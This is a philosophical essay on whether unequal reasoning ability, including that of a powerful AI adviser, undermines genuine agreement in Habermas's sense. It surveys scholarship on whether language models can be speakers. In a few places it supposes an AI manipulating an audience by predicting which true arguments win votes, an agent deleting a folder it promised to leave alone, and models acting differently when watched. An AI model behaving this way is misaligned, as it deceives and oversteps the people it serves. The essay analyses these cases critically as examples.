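All these hearers could understand what they read, but they lacked time, background knowledge and a way to check it. Any of them could have made up some of the difference by spending an evening searching online. In the 2025 experiments, an AI system with web search agreed closely with professional fact-checkers about which claims were true and which were false. In the 2026 contest, limiting the speed and length of the AI system's responses was enough to bring it down to the level of good human debaters.

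These are real cognitive asymmetries, gaps between speakers in the power to find, follow, assess or predict the effect of arguments. An extreme asymmetry would be one that the weaker party could not close even with time and help, and none of these is extreme. Ines lost to Paul because he was quicker. With a week and a sheet of paper, she could have answered all eleven points, and the residents could have followed her. No experiment here gave people an argument that they could not have followed given a year and any experts they wanted to ask.

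## How equal the speakers must be

Ines, the engineer, lost the argument about the boiler even though she was Paul's equal under every rule that Habermas borrowed from Alexy. Either the rules require more equality than they state, or someone can win a perfectly fair discussion by talking faster. These two possibilities are easier to think about in a case where the gap between the speakers is much wider and nobody misbehaves.

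### The reservoir

Suppose a city takes a third of its water from a reservoir. The city assembly has sixty members, among them a nurse, a bus driver, two lawyers and a retired surveyor. An adviser tells them to close the reservoir before the autumn rains because the dam is likely to fail. The adviser concluded this from how the foundations, the groundwater and some abandoned mine workings affect one another. Closing the reservoir would mean two summers of rationing and ruin eleven farms. The adviser reasons far better than any member, has nothing to gain, and answers every question truthfully. The members are free to vote no. For now it makes no difference whether the adviser is a person or an AI system.

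The adviser is ahead of the members in four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

One gap is in information. The adviser has forty years of pressure readings and the miners' old maps. This gap is the easiest to close, since the adviser can hand the papers over, and it has little to do with reasoning. A bystander who saw a car crash knows more about it than the cleverest judge. Each side also tends to have information the other lacks. The bus driver knows which streets already flood, and the farmers know how much water their wells held in the last drought.

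Speakers can also differ in speed. The AI system typically made 37 claims in a debating-contest conversation, and a hearer who needed ten minutes to check each one would need over six hours. An adjournment closes this gap if the matter can wait, but it may not be able to when the rains are coming.

The adviser is also better at finding arguments and at following them, which are separate abilities. The surveyor might never have thought of the mine workings but still follow the point once someone explains it, as many people can follow a proof they could not have discovered. If she cannot follow it, more papers and a longer adjournment will not help her.

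Finally, the adviser can predict how the members will react, but they cannot predict the adviser. It may know that a presentation starting with the mine maps will win forty-one votes and one starting with the farms only twenty-six, although every sentence in both is true. This gap can remain after the others close, since a member could come to understand dams as well as the adviser does and still be easy to predict. Old friends can predict each other about equally well, and each knows that the other can.

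### Equal permission or comparable ability

Alexy's first rule admits everyone who is competent to speak and act. On the threshold reading, the theory demands no further equality. A person either meets this standard or doesn't, and being far more competent than others gives her no extra rights and does them no harm. For a similar purpose, the American political philosopher John Rawls used the example of a circle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where all the points inside are equally inside even though some are nearer the centre.

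This reading has much in its favor. In a mathematics seminar, the ablest person may spot an error in a colleague's proof that he would have missed for years. When she points it out, he sees it for himself and thanks her. She has not wronged him by being more able, and a rule that made her hold back until the others caught up would have deprived the seminar of the better argument. Requiring equal ability would also rule out discussion between almost any two people.

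On the comparative reading, equal chances to speak are worth little without comparable ability to use them. Habermas's ideal speech situation, which requires equal chances to speak, can be cited in support if a "chance" means a real prospect and not only permission. A tenant representing herself in court against her landlord's barrister has the same permission to cross-examine witnesses as the barrister, but almost no prospect of doing it well.

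Habermas's history of public debate, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), gives some support to both readings. It describes eighteenth-century salons and coffee houses. Honneth recalls in *The Normative Individuality of the Other* (2026) that every argument there was supposed to carry equal weight, regardless of the speaker's status or power. Participants set aside rank but not education. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this public was in theory open to any literate person but in practice consisted almost entirely of educated men with property. When the public grew far beyond this group, its members could no longer treat material inequality as a private matter and began to argue about it.

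In the 1990s several political theorists objected that unequal reasoning ability is a problem for deliberative democracy, the view that legitimate decisions come from public reasoning among citizens as well as from counting votes. Jack Knight and James Johnson argued in a 1997 essay that political equality in such a democracy requires more than access to the debate. Citizens also need the resources and capacities to work out what they want and to put it in terms that might persuade others. Knight and Johnson called for an equal opportunity to influence others rather than equal influence, because under equal influence good arguments could count for no more than bad ones. They thought someone who cannot frame a claim does not really have this opportunity.

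James Bohman called the condition of people who lack these abilities "political poverty". The politically poor cannot get their concerns discussed or escape the resulting decisions, and more powerful participants can take their silence for consent. If nobody in the assembly objects to the ninth step of the adviser's analysis because nobody understood it, the minutes will show no objection, and the assembly could easily mistake its own silence for consent.

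In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders cited research showing that on American juries, men tended to speak more than women, and jurors with more education and status more than those with less. She wanted democrats to make room for testimony, in which people describe their experiences without first having to show that these bear on the common good. Iris Marion Young argued that calm speech that moves in order from premises to a conclusion is a style some people learn at school and at work and others do not, and that people in meetings that reward it may mistake it for reason itself. She wanted storytelling and rhetoric to count as well.

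A defender of the threshold reading can accept much of this. Jurors who ignore a woman because she is a woman are listening badly, and they can listen better without anyone's talents changing. Habermas also came to accept that rights to speak need support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the system of rights in *Between Facts and Norms* includes equal opportunities to take part in forming the political will, as well as the living conditions people need to use their other rights. These rights guarantee everyone a minimum without limiting abler speakers. Bohman also asks for a minimum. On his account, people have escaped political poverty when they can start a public discussion of their own concerns and get others to take it up.

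Sanders's and Young's remedies would also solve only part of the problem at the reservoir. Sanders and Young worry mainly that hearers overrate polished speakers, whereas the adviser does reason better. The assembly would learn something it needs to know from the farmers' stories, but they would not help anyone judge whether the dam will fail.

Still, the minimum skill a speaker needs cannot be fixed, because it depends on how well the others argue. The economist Amartya Sen argued similarly about poverty that what a person needs in order to do the same thing depends on what others have. He used Adam Smith's example of a labourer who needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame, though people in earlier times had managed without one. Likewise, the skill that lets the nurse hold her own against the two lawyers may be useless against the adviser.

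So it seems best to call a hearer equal enough if, with the time and help she can actually get, she can raise a relevant objection and tell whether the reply answers it. Talent above this threshold does no harm. But the comparative reading was right that the threshold varies with the argument and with the person making it.

By this standard, gaps in information and speed need not matter if the adviser shares its papers and the assembly can wait. A gap in skill matters once the members cannot tell whether the adviser has answered them. The gap in prediction is harder to classify, because a member might be able to judge every argument she hears and still hear only those the adviser expected her to accept.

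### Analysts and patients

Habermas wrote about several relationships in which one party starts far ahead of the other, and he accepted some and rejected others. He did not write about an adviser like this one.

In *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), Habermas took psychoanalysis as a model of how people free themselves through reflection. *Psychoanalysis and the Methodology of Critique* explains how he restated Freud's theory in terms of communication. In his version, unconscious wishes are those a person has shut out of public language, and they still disrupt her communication with herself in dreams and slips of the tongue. The analyst helps her recover them. Kaplon (2008), in *Psychoanalysis in the Writings of Jürgen Habermas*, stresses that the therapist plays only a supporting role in this account and that the analysis is the patient's own work.

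The patient can still say yes or no to an interpretation, but neither answer settles whether it is right. Freud admitted that her "no" may be resistance and that her "yes" may be worth just as little. Habermas agreed, and held that an interpretation proves itself only if she comes to recognise herself in it and can carry on her life story with its help. In ordinary conversation, by contrast, a hearer who says no is owed an answer. An adviser that took the assembly's objections as symptoms of panic would be treating its members as patients instead of giving them that answer.

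In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas used the term "therapeutic critique" for argument that clears up systematic self-deception. He distinguished it from discourse because the roles are asymmetrical. Doctor and patient do not face each other as proponent and opponent, and they can meet the conditions of discourse only after the treatment has succeeded. Until then, the inequality is bearable because the patient came voluntarily and can stop treatment, professional rules restrain the analyst, and, above all, the treatment is supposed to end with the patient no longer needing it.

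Hans-Georg Gadamer, a philosopher of interpretation who had a long dispute with Habermas, asked how far a psychoanalyst's authority extends. An analyst who starts interpreting his friends' remarks over dinner has no such authority, because they are not his patients. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Habermas reports a related criticism, that the unequal relationship between analyst and patient cannot be the right form for people's emancipation.

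### Enlighteners and the people they enlighten

Habermas returned to the problem in the introduction to a 1971 edition of *Theory and Practice*. Here the stronger party is a group with a critical theory of society, and the weaker party is the people it describes as deceived about their own interests, such as workers with too little class consciousness. Habermas thought that the theorists could not avoid claiming, for a time, to see better, but that they had to correct this claim, because "in a process of enlightenment there can only be participants". They can regard their theory as confirmed only when the people it describes come to accept it without compulsion. They also may not commit those people to a dangerous political struggle, since only those who would run the risks can say which ones they are prepared to take.

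Freyenhagen (2026), in *Enlightening Adorno's and Kant's contrasting answers to the question how to write*, describes the problem that Habermas was trying to avoid. A writer who wants readers to think for themselves but directs their thinking becomes their guardian and defeats his own purpose. Freyenhagen makes this charge against Kant, whose essay on enlightenment urged readers to do without guardians, though it might seem to fit Horkheimer and Adorno.

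Misgeld (1981), in *Habermas's Retreat from Hermeneutics*, argues that Habermas's critical theory never removes the asymmetry between the theorist and the people the theory describes. A patient can reject what her analyst suggests about her childhood without changing the analyst's general theory. Similarly, people can accept or reject particular claims that a critical theorist makes about them, but they can assess the theory itself only by its own standards, and Misgeld doubts that they could ever become its critics. He contrasts this with the women's movement, which began with things women found intolerable, such as confinement to the home. The movement did not wait for anyone to establish that women's interests could be generalised, and it had to defy such requirements to be heard at all.

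Misgeld has found a weakness in agreement as a test. Suppose the adviser teaches the members the methods of hydrology, and they use those methods to confirm the adviser's conclusion. They now agree as something like equals, but they have had no independent check on the methods. "Never" goes too far, though, because every student starts in this position and some later overturn what they learned. By the end of the 1960s, many geologists who had been taught that continents don't move had accepted that they do. But only people who can master what they are taught can overturn it in this way.

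### Experts and citizens

Most citizens will not become hydrologists, however long the discussion lasts, so an expert's lead over them is not temporary in the way an analyst's is supposed to be. Habermas set out three models of this relationship in an essay on science and politics, later included in *Toward a Rational Society*. Sager (2007), in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, dates the essay to 1963.

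In the decisionistic model, politicians choose the ends and experts supply the means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this model assumes that values are subjective and no argument can reconcile them, so leaders must pick between them or add up people's preferences. The assembly would tell the adviser how much water the city wants and what it will pay, and leave the rest to calculation. In the technocratic model, the experts' findings effectively determine the choice. Growth, stability or security count as objective necessities, and nobody gets to ask what kind of security people want, or why. The adviser would report that safety requires closure, and the assembly would approve the timetable. Under either model, public discussion has no chance to change what people want.

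Habermas preferred a pragmatistic model, which he associated with the American philosopher John Dewey. Experts and politicians question each other, and both revise their initial views. When the members learn what would be lost through closure, they may realise that they have never settled how much flood risk they would accept to save the farms. When the adviser learns how much the farms matter, it may look for a way to keep the reservoir half full. Sager describes the arrangement as pragmatic, non-hierarchical cooperation between science and politics. Habermas also wanted the wider public involved, because experts can serve people's needs only if people can say in their own language what those needs are. He doubted that the conditions for this existed at the time, partly because so much research was secret and the public had lost the habit of political discussion.

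Sager turned the three models into types of governance and used a written survey to compare how the Swiss cantons handled alcohol prevention. Cantons where administrators dominated had broad and adequate policy designs, while cantons where either scientists or politicians had a lot of influence delivered more. The best combination was a dominant administration with close ties to scientists. These results concern the quality of policies and services. They don't show whether anyone outside the administration could have disputed the advice, which was what mattered to Habermas.

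In the pragmatistic model, the inequality is tolerable because it covers only part of the question. The expert knows more about dams, the citizens know more about what they need, and the decision depends on both. Neither side has to match the other's knowledge, but the citizens must remain better placed than the expert to judge some part of the question. Habermas (2006), in *Political Communication in Media Society*, sets a similar condition for mass democracies, where most people follow politics as an audience. Discussion among an informed elite can help make decisions legitimate only if there is feedback between that discussion and a responsive civil society.

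### Parents and designers

Parents have more power over an infant than any expert has over a citizen. They determine a child's language, her school and much of her character before she can have a view. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Habermas argued that this is acceptable because upbringing, however one-sided, works through communication, so a growing child can question and reject her parents' expectations. For example, a daughter raised to be a violinist can tell her parents at seventeen that the ambition was theirs, and stop playing. Habermas thought that even if her upbringing had left her with a neurosis, she might still overcome it through analysis.

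Habermas objected to parents choosing a healthy child's genes to give her a talent. *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015) describes the hope behind such proposals, that people with improved capacities would live better and society would benefit too. His objection would stand even if that hope came true. The daughter can argue with what her parents told her, but a gene contains no claim for her to dispute. As Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* summarises the point, the designer denies her the right to endorse or repudiate the project. New Humanist's *The Future of Human Nature* describes Habermas's further fear that she would see the designer as co-author of her life, which could undermine her ability to take part in a moral community. She also cannot change places with her designer, because she cannot design him in return.

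Habermas made an exception for preventing grave disease, where parents can reasonably presume that the child would agree. This shows that he objected to more than inequality. A doctor who corrects a gene for a fatal illness has as much power over the embryo as the parents who want a musician, but almost anyone would agree to the correction, while the daughter may not share her parents' preference.

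The argument has had many critics. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, explains why it resonates with people, as similar objections by C. S. Lewis and Paul Ramsey did, and argues that it fails. One obvious reply is that genes do not fix a life, so the girl with designed musical gifts can sell her violin too. Another is that ordinary upbringing can be just as hard to undo. For example, nobody consents to their first language, and an adult cannot change which language they grew up with.

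These replies weaken Habermas's claim about genes, but they use the same standard he did. They are meant to show that the designed child can answer back after all, or that the ordinary child cannot do so as fully as Habermas supposed.

### Answering back

The patient, the worker and the child can all start far behind the stronger party. Habermas accepts this because each of them can later take up what the stronger party said and dispute it as an equal. He objects to genetic design because a genetically designed child cannot do this. His judgments suggest a reversibility condition, under which an unequal exchange is acceptable if the weaker party can later answer the stronger one as an equal. Habermas did not state this as a general principle for all these cases, though he came close in the book on genetics, where he complains that designer and designed can never exchange roles.

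Citizens do not have to know as much as the experts before they join the argument, because they can already speak about their own needs. On technical questions, almost every citizen may remain behind the experts for life, but in a society with open universities and published research, the public as a whole can catch up. A bus driver's daughter, for example, may study hydrology, join the dam inspectorate and find that the last generation of experts was wrong. This possibility is probably much of what makes dependence on experts tolerable.

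The reversibility condition needs tightening in two places, the first of which concerns timing. Suppose the adviser teaches the city's children so well that in fifteen years a new assembly can follow the whole analysis and finds a mistake in it. Its members can now answer the adviser as equals, but the eleven farms are gone. Reversing the roles is different from reversing the decision. The assembly might refill the reservoir without ever understanding why the adviser wanted it closed, or it might fully understand a decision that nobody can undo. The would-be violinist can reverse both, since she can win the argument with her parents and also sell the violin.

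The other difficulty is that the stronger party helps form the person who will later judge it. A woman may approve of how her parents raised her because they raised her to approve. Her approval is evidence that they did well only to the extent that a bad upbringing would have been less likely to produce it. Habermas accepted that a genetically designed child who grows up glad of her gifts might not feel that anyone had imposed on her. But he argued that parents cannot count on this, because they do not know beforehand what their child will want.

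An adviser with great powers of prediction might foresee which members would be grateful in ten years, and perhaps see how to make them grateful. So the weaker party needs more than an eventual chance to answer. She must be able to answer no, and the stronger party must not have arranged matters so that she never will.

### A gap that never closes

If no amount of teaching will ever enable the members or their grandchildren to judge the adviser's case about the dam, they resemble a patient whose analysis never ends. Alexis de Tocqueville drew a similar contrast in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), when he imagined a mild government that looks after its citizens in everything. He wrote that such a power would be like a parent's if it prepared people for adulthood, but that it tries to keep them children permanently.

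Tocqueville's government chooses to keep its citizens dependent, whereas the adviser may do all it can to teach the members and find that they cannot learn enough. The adviser is then not at fault, but even good teaching does not satisfy the reversibility condition if the members will never be able to correct the adviser.

A permanently unequal relationship is not always objectionable. A man may manage the money of a sister with a severe intellectual disability and explain to her each month what he has done, knowing that she will never be able to check it. If he manages it well and listens to what she wants, he does not wrong her. Habermas also allows what he calls advocatory discourse, in which people arguing about a norm imagine the point of view of those who cannot take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he has to allow it, because a norm may affect people who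 are not yet born.

But the brother could hardly claim that he and his sister had reached an agreement about her investments, even if she nodded whenever he explained them. The reversibility condition makes most sense as a condition on claims to have reached agreement. When it is not met, the stronger party may still act well, as a good guardian does, but he cannot use the weaker party's yes to show that his reasons withstood her scrutiny.

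The assembly's resemblance to the sister depends on which gaps are permanent. The members may never be able to follow the analysis of the dam, but they may still be the best judges of how two summers of rationing would affect their lives. If they tell the adviser that it has underestimated the hardship, it has a reason to change its advice. They are then answering it as equals, though on the dam itself they can only defer to it or refuse to.

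If the adviser also knew better than the members what they would come to want, and could foresee each objection, the members could tell it much less. They would still have some standing in the decision, because it depends partly on what they are willing to accept. Even if the adviser correctly predicted that the farmers would take compensation for their land, the farmers would not have agreed to anything until somebody asked them.

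## Whether an AI system can be a speaker in Habermas's sense

In the reservoir example, it made no difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI system. It starts to matter when the members ask whether they are reaching an understanding with anyone at all. Talk with a powerful AI system might fail to be communicative action because the system lacks something every speaker needs, as does a parrot that has learned to shout "Fire!" It might also fail because the system is too capable for its hearers to be partners in the exchange, but that objection would apply equally to a person of superhuman intelligence. The possible lack comes first, because if the system is not a speaker, it has no communicative relation with its hearers that its ability could undermine.

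### What Habermas asks of a speaker

Habermas wrote about speech between people. He never took up generative AI systematically, as Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, points out. But his work implies at least five conditions. A speaker

1. raises validity claims;
2. can answer for them, by giving reasons when a hearer objects;
3. has a sincerity that hearers can doubt and that her later conduct can bear out;
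4. shares a "lifeworld" with her hearers, Habermas's word for the background of everyday understanding that people take for granted when they talk;
5. can change course because of reasons, and can even revise the rules she has been following.

The flight attendant who tells a passenger to stop smoking meets all five conditions. She can defend the regulation, and she would look like a hypocrite if he found her smoking in the galley. Both know how dangerous a fire in a closed cabin would be. If he shows her that the cigarette is a plastic toy, she will withdraw the demand.

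Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict how text continues and then get further training in conversation. When a chatbot tells a user that a film starts at eight, the sentence has the form of an assertion, and the user acts on it. Philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot has asserted anything. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) records two sceptical positions, one that language models cannot perform speech acts at all and another that they can perform only assertions.

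Monti objects that each validity claim rests on a relation that language models lack. A claim to truth rests on contact with the natural world, a claim to rightness on social relationships, and a claim to sincerity on an inner life. The objection is less convincing about truth than it used to be, because an AI agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and retract its statement that the program works. Its claim has then been tested against something other than text. The objection is stronger about rightness. The student could tell the professor that he was not her employee because both of them had a place in a university, with rights and duties attached. It is hard to say what comparable place would entitle a chatbot to tell a user off.

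*AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024) argued that nobody can check a language model's sincerity against its conduct, because it does nothing except write. But AI agents do act, and if one writes that it will leave a folder alone and then deletes it, a user has good grounds for distrust. It is still disputed whether such a system has any inner state that it could misreport. Without settling that dispute, researchers can study whether the reasons a system states are the ones that produced its answer.

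Habermas distinguished the "subjective mind" of an individual from the "objective mind", the shared meanings that a culture stores in its language and other symbols. He thought that comparing the mind to a computer overlooked how people come to think by growing up among others. Monti observes that language models do not quite fit that comparison, because they learn from the objective mind itself, through an enormous body of human writing. But they have no lifeworld of their own. The adviser may know more than any member of the assembly about what people have written on drought, but it has never experienced thirst. This matters less for its argument about the old mine workings, which depends on rock and water pressure rather than on experience that the members have and the adviser lacks.

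On changing course, Monti grants that chatbots correct mistakes and adapt to the user, but denies that they can question the guidelines their developers impose. If a developer bans a word, Monti writes, the chatbot cannot use it, contest the ban or revise it. This conflates contesting a rule with revising it. A current chatbot can argue fluently against one of its own rules, but even if it wins the argument, the rule stays in force until the developer changes it. The flight attendant cannot rewrite the smoking regulations during a flight either, but she can campaign against them through her union or resign.

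### Agents, authors and machines

The philosophers who apply Habermas to language models mostly agree on what these systems lack and disagree about what they are.

Hila (2026), in *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem*, calls large language models "asymmetrical communicative agents". They meet the behavioural conditions for communicative action but not the intentional ones, because they lack a full "cognitive-volitional" complex (roughly, beliefs and a will of their own). They therefore cannot yet perform genuine illocutionary acts, although what they write has large perlocutionary effects. Hila treats this as a matter of degree. A speaker with no will of its own is also easy for others to use, and Hila warns that people can use these systems for strategic action in what looks like ordinary conversation.

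Hila also holds that language models can advance validity claims, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account. For Habermas, people raise validity claims by performing illocutionary acts such as asserting and requesting. If the chatbot has not asserted that the film starts at eight, it is unclear whose claim the user rejects by saying that the film doesn't start then. One could reply that the user can test the sentence wherever it came from, but then the claim would belong to the text rather than to a speaker.

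Monti (2026) argues that chatbots are not agents at all but "linguistic machines", which converse without the competence or agency that the same conversation would show in a person. Most of the paper is about how chatbots affect the people who talk to them. Habermas held that people cannot work out their needs and values entirely alone, because others must be able to criticise the terms in which each person sees her own interests. In Monti's view, a user who rethinks her values with a chatbot is doing so alone, though she may feel that she has company.

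Monti connects this with what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which people with rich or unsettled values come to reason with a ready-made version supplied by an institution. Suppose every member of the assembly prepares for the debate with the same chatbot, which always calls the farms "assets at risk". The members may arrive ready to discuss compensation without having thought to ask whether a family should have to leave land it has worked for a century. Whoever chose the vocabulary has influenced the vote without offering an argument that anyone could reject. Monti sees a risk here of what the political philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination, the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's choices.

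The risk depends on how firmly developers can fix the vocabulary. Monti cites research in which language models expressed values that shifted erratically with language and context. A chatbot that called the farms assets one day and homes the next would confuse the assembly more than capture it.

The 2024 paper is more positive about language models. In it, Monti accepts them as authors because they write original text that can clarify a debate, bring in neglected ideas and help people who never learned to argue in public. Monti compares them with animals, which take part in human life but can't bear responsibility for what they do, so people bear it instead. But the models' competence is "structurally derivative", meaning that any authority their claims to truth have comes from the writing they learned from. Both papers deny that language models are communicative agents, but they count as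 a single opinion because the later one builds on the earlier and partly revises it.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also treats a chatbot's output as material for people to interpret and evaluate. It disagrees with Hila by describing the asymmetry between people and language models as structural rather than quantitative. If the difference is structural, making a model more capable brings it no closer to being a speaker.

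Leighton's distinction in *Do LLMs Speak?* between being responsive to norms and owning them explains much of this disagreement. Being responsive to norms means adjusting and correcting what one says in ways that keep a conversation on track. Owning them means treating what one says as a commitment for which others may hold one to account. Leighton argues that language models already take part in linguistic practice because they are responsive to norms, though they do not own them. A two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" also takes part, without any elaborate intentions about what her mother should recognise. Taking part in this way is enough for many purposes, but not for Habermas, who holds that hearers accept what a speaker says because the speaker has undertaken to defend it.

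*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Perc, 2025) gives the most sceptical account, describing language models as pattern-completion systems that form no beliefs about the world. Perc argues that in people who rely on them, plausible wording replaces evaluation and produces "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". Hila's sharpest example of knowledge that people can now use without understanding it is evidence against part of this account. AI systems produce mathematical proofs that are certified as correct by Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line and does not accept merely plausible wording. Perc could answer that Lean does the evaluating. But the AI system has to find a proof before Lean can check it, and Perc's description is probably missing something because it doesn't explain how language models find so many.

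Strategic action requires aims, so anyone who says that language models have none should also hesitate to accuse them of it. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) avoids this problem by reading Habermas's categories functionally. On this reading, a model's behaviour has the structure of strategic action, whatever its inner states, if the model changes its manner to suit its audience while the topic, task and content stay the same. This criterion is too broad. A doctor who stops using Latin terms when she turns from a colleague to a patient also meets it, but she changes her manner in order to be understood. Still, a functional reading is fair if it covers both strategic and communicative action. Someone who calls a chatbot strategic because of how it behaves cannot then refuse to call it communicative on the ground that it has no inner life.

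### Testing for communication

Whether an AI system can be a speaker in Habermas's sense depends largely on what happens inside a language model, and Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, doubts that anyone can infer this from the model's design. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, persuaded many users that it understood them, but anyone who read its roughly 200 lines of code could see the tricks. Nobody can read a neural network in this way. Knowing that developers set up a model only to complete text doesn't settle much either. Working out what writers mean may be the easiest way to complete their sentences, and if so, training may have produced a system that does it.

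Bonard proposes studying AI systems the way psychologists study people, whose brains they do not fully understand either. Researchers would take the best theory of human communication, list the mental capacities it requires, find experiments that detect those capacities, and run them on the AI system. Human-like results would be evidence that the system can communicate.

The theory Bonard has in mind descends from the philosopher Paul Grice, for whom communicating means getting others to recognise an intention that one displays openly. Suppose Ludo makes a detective suspect Merel by secretly leaving her handkerchief at the scene of a murder. He has not communicated anything, because he hides his intention. If the detective asks who did it and Ludo looks him in the eye and throws down the handkerchief, he has communicated. Communicating requires, among other things, understanding what other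 people believe, even when they are wrong, and what they mean beyond their literal words. For example, someone who asks whether Joe brought beer and hears that Joe forgot his wallet should conclude that there is no beer.

The results Bonard collected, mostly unimpressive, come from 2023 models and are now of historical interest, but the difficulties with the method remain. An image classifier that has learned to look for grass may seem to recognise cows until it is shown one on a beach. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a robot that converses exactly as a certain person would by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. It would pass any test of conversation without being intelligent. Bonard answers that good tests must probe the steps between hearing and replying, as well as the replies. For the same reason, counting the signs of trust-building in chatbots' messages, as Dönmez and Falenska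 did for a different purpose, would prove little. If communication requires felt experience, tests of behaviour may never be able to detect it. Bonard thinks most theories of communication do not require felt experience, though consoling a grieving friend might.

Bonard's tests have a simpler limitation for Habermas's question. Passing all of them would show that a system can mean something and communicate it, but not that it will take responsibility for what it says. A liar has every capacity on Grice's list, and Ludo communicates perfectly well with the handkerchief even if he committed the murder himself.

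Passing the test should still impress Hila, who objects that the intentions are missing, especially if the system also kept its own goals from one conversation to the next. It would be less persuasive to Monti, who wants a system that shares in human life and can revise its own guiding norms for reasons. Monti says that better explanations would bring chatbots closer to reciprocity but would not achieve it. Leighton's distinction requires a different kind of evidence, showing that a system can treat its statements as commitments and that people can really hold it to them. High scores alone would not change the conclusion of *Asymmetric Communication*.

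Of the five conditions, current systems seem to fail answerability most clearly. A chatbot will give reasons whenever a user asks for them, but if the reasons are bad, it apologises and faces no further consequences.

### Who answers for what the system says

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr imagines a future household assistant called Alexa 2.0. It tells its owner in Amsterdam that a film starts at eight, but that is the start time in Hong Kong. The assistant promises to be more careful. When a person says something false, they owe something to the person who relied on it. Here the only possible bearer of that obligation is the assistant, which seems incapable of having obligations to anyone.

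Several philosophers have defended versions of the fallback view that the communicative relation holds between the user and the people who build, own or run the system, and that the chatbot only passes on their message, as a form letter does. Löhr objects that the makers of a learning system neither control nor foresee its particular sentences. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a similar point in 2004 with the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, which the manufacturer could not have predicted. Löhr concludes that either chatbots do not speak, in which case we have no words for what they do, or we must broaden our notion of responsibility so that a chatbot can bear some, and prefers the second option.

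The lack of foresight seems less damaging than Löhr suggests. A bus company answers for its drivers' mistakes without predicting them, and a company that sells a chatbot could commit in advance to answer for whatever the chatbot tells its customers.

Answering for advice can mean paying for the harm if it is wrong or giving the reasons for it. Habermas's warranty promises reasons, and money cannot replace them. If the adviser's builders persuade the city to close the reservoir and the dam turns out to have been sound, they can pay the eleven farms. But suppose the surveyor asks them, before the vote, why the groundwater matters. If the adviser's reasoning is opaque, meaning hidden but possible to follow, they may be able to uncover it and explain it. If it is incomprehensible to them as well, they can only put her question back to the system. The builders may also have no opinion about the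 dam, in which case there is no belief of theirs behind the advice for anyone to doubt.

They could offer a different warranty, that the adviser has been right about forty other dams. This is a proper reason, and the surveyor can examine the record and dispute it. But it is a reason to defer to the adviser, and she can't learn from it what is wrong with this dam.

In the 2024 paper, Monti divides responsibility for an AI-written text among owners, developers, users and anyone who passes the text on. Monti argues that they should disclose that an AI system wrote it, and that whoever brings it into a debate should be ready to respond when someone contests it. Such people act as "moral proxies" for a system that cannot answer for itself. This works well when an assembly member gets an argument from a chatbot, checks it and presents it as one she is prepared to defend, much as politicians do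 with speeches written by others. A member who cannot follow the argument cannot serve as a proxy, because she can only repeat it when someone objects.

### Arguments without a speaker

Even if no AI system is a speaker and nobody can stand in for one, an AI system's arguments might still exert unforced force, as the arguments in a book do. One example is Euclid's proof that no finite list of prime numbers is complete. Multiplying the listed primes together and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so none of its prime factors are on the list. A student who works through this accepts the conclusion because she sees why it holds. Euclid is long dead and cannot reply to her, and it would make no difference if he had never believed the proof.

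Leighton notes that maps, diagrams and scientific models have no intentions either, and yet people draw inferences from them, correct them and act on them. Habermas's view of reading also supports this, because he held that readers can understand reasons only by weighing them as reasons, so they must answer even a silent text with something like a yes or a no. He added that a reader must grasp why the author felt justified in writing as he did. With a language model, Monti says, she can only proceed "as if" there were such an author, though she loses nothing by pretending when the text is Euclid's proof.

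A reader depends more on someone vouching for a text when it reports a fact than when it makes an argument. If a guidebook says that the ferry runs on Sundays, nothing on the page shows that it does, so she relies on somebody having checked. The adviser's case for closing the reservoir contains both inferences and reported facts. The members can test some of the inferences themselves, but they have to take forty years of pressure readings from someone, so having a human being vouch for the instruments matters a great deal.

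A chatbot has an advantage over a book because a reader who gets stuck can ask it questions. But a book presents the same argument to everyone, so a reviewer who finds a mistake can warn later readers. A chatbot's explanation may have only one reader, who can't know what a second would have noticed. The assembly could partly fix this by publishing the adviser's answers and inviting other engineers to challenge them.

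But neither a book nor a chatbot that isn't a speaker can be a party to an agreement. If the argument convinces the members, they have come to an understanding with one another and not with the adviser. That may be all they need, since a council that adopts a plan from a textbook needs only its members' agreement. They then have to give each other the reasons themselves. If the nurse doesn't see why the groundwater matters, she can press the surveyor, who voted for closure and must explain it or admit that she doesn't see it either.

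## The argument that an extreme gap rules out genuine exchange

Suppose that nobody in the city understands why the groundwater matters, that no hydrologist they call understands it either, and that no amount of teaching would help. The adviser still answers every question truthfully, and the members still vote to close the reservoir. Habermas's definitions supply most of an argument that the adviser and the members have not reached an understanding, and that the adviser has acted strategically however good its intentions:

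1. An exchange is communicative only if the hearer can take a yes-or-no position on what the speaker claims.
2. To take such a position, the hearer must grasp the reasons that would make good the claim.
3. Across an extreme gap, the hearer cannot grasp those reasons.
4. The hearer's assent must then come from something other than reasons, and a speaker who relies on such assent acts strategically.

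Premise 1 is close to Habermas's definition, so anyone who uses his vocabulary should grant it. "Can" has to mean more than being free to say yes or no without understanding the reasons for either answer, since a yes-or-no position rests on reasons. The other three premises are much easier to doubt.

### Knowing what makes a claim acceptable

Premise 2 rests on Habermas's theory of meaning, which holds that "we understand a speech act when we know what makes it acceptable."

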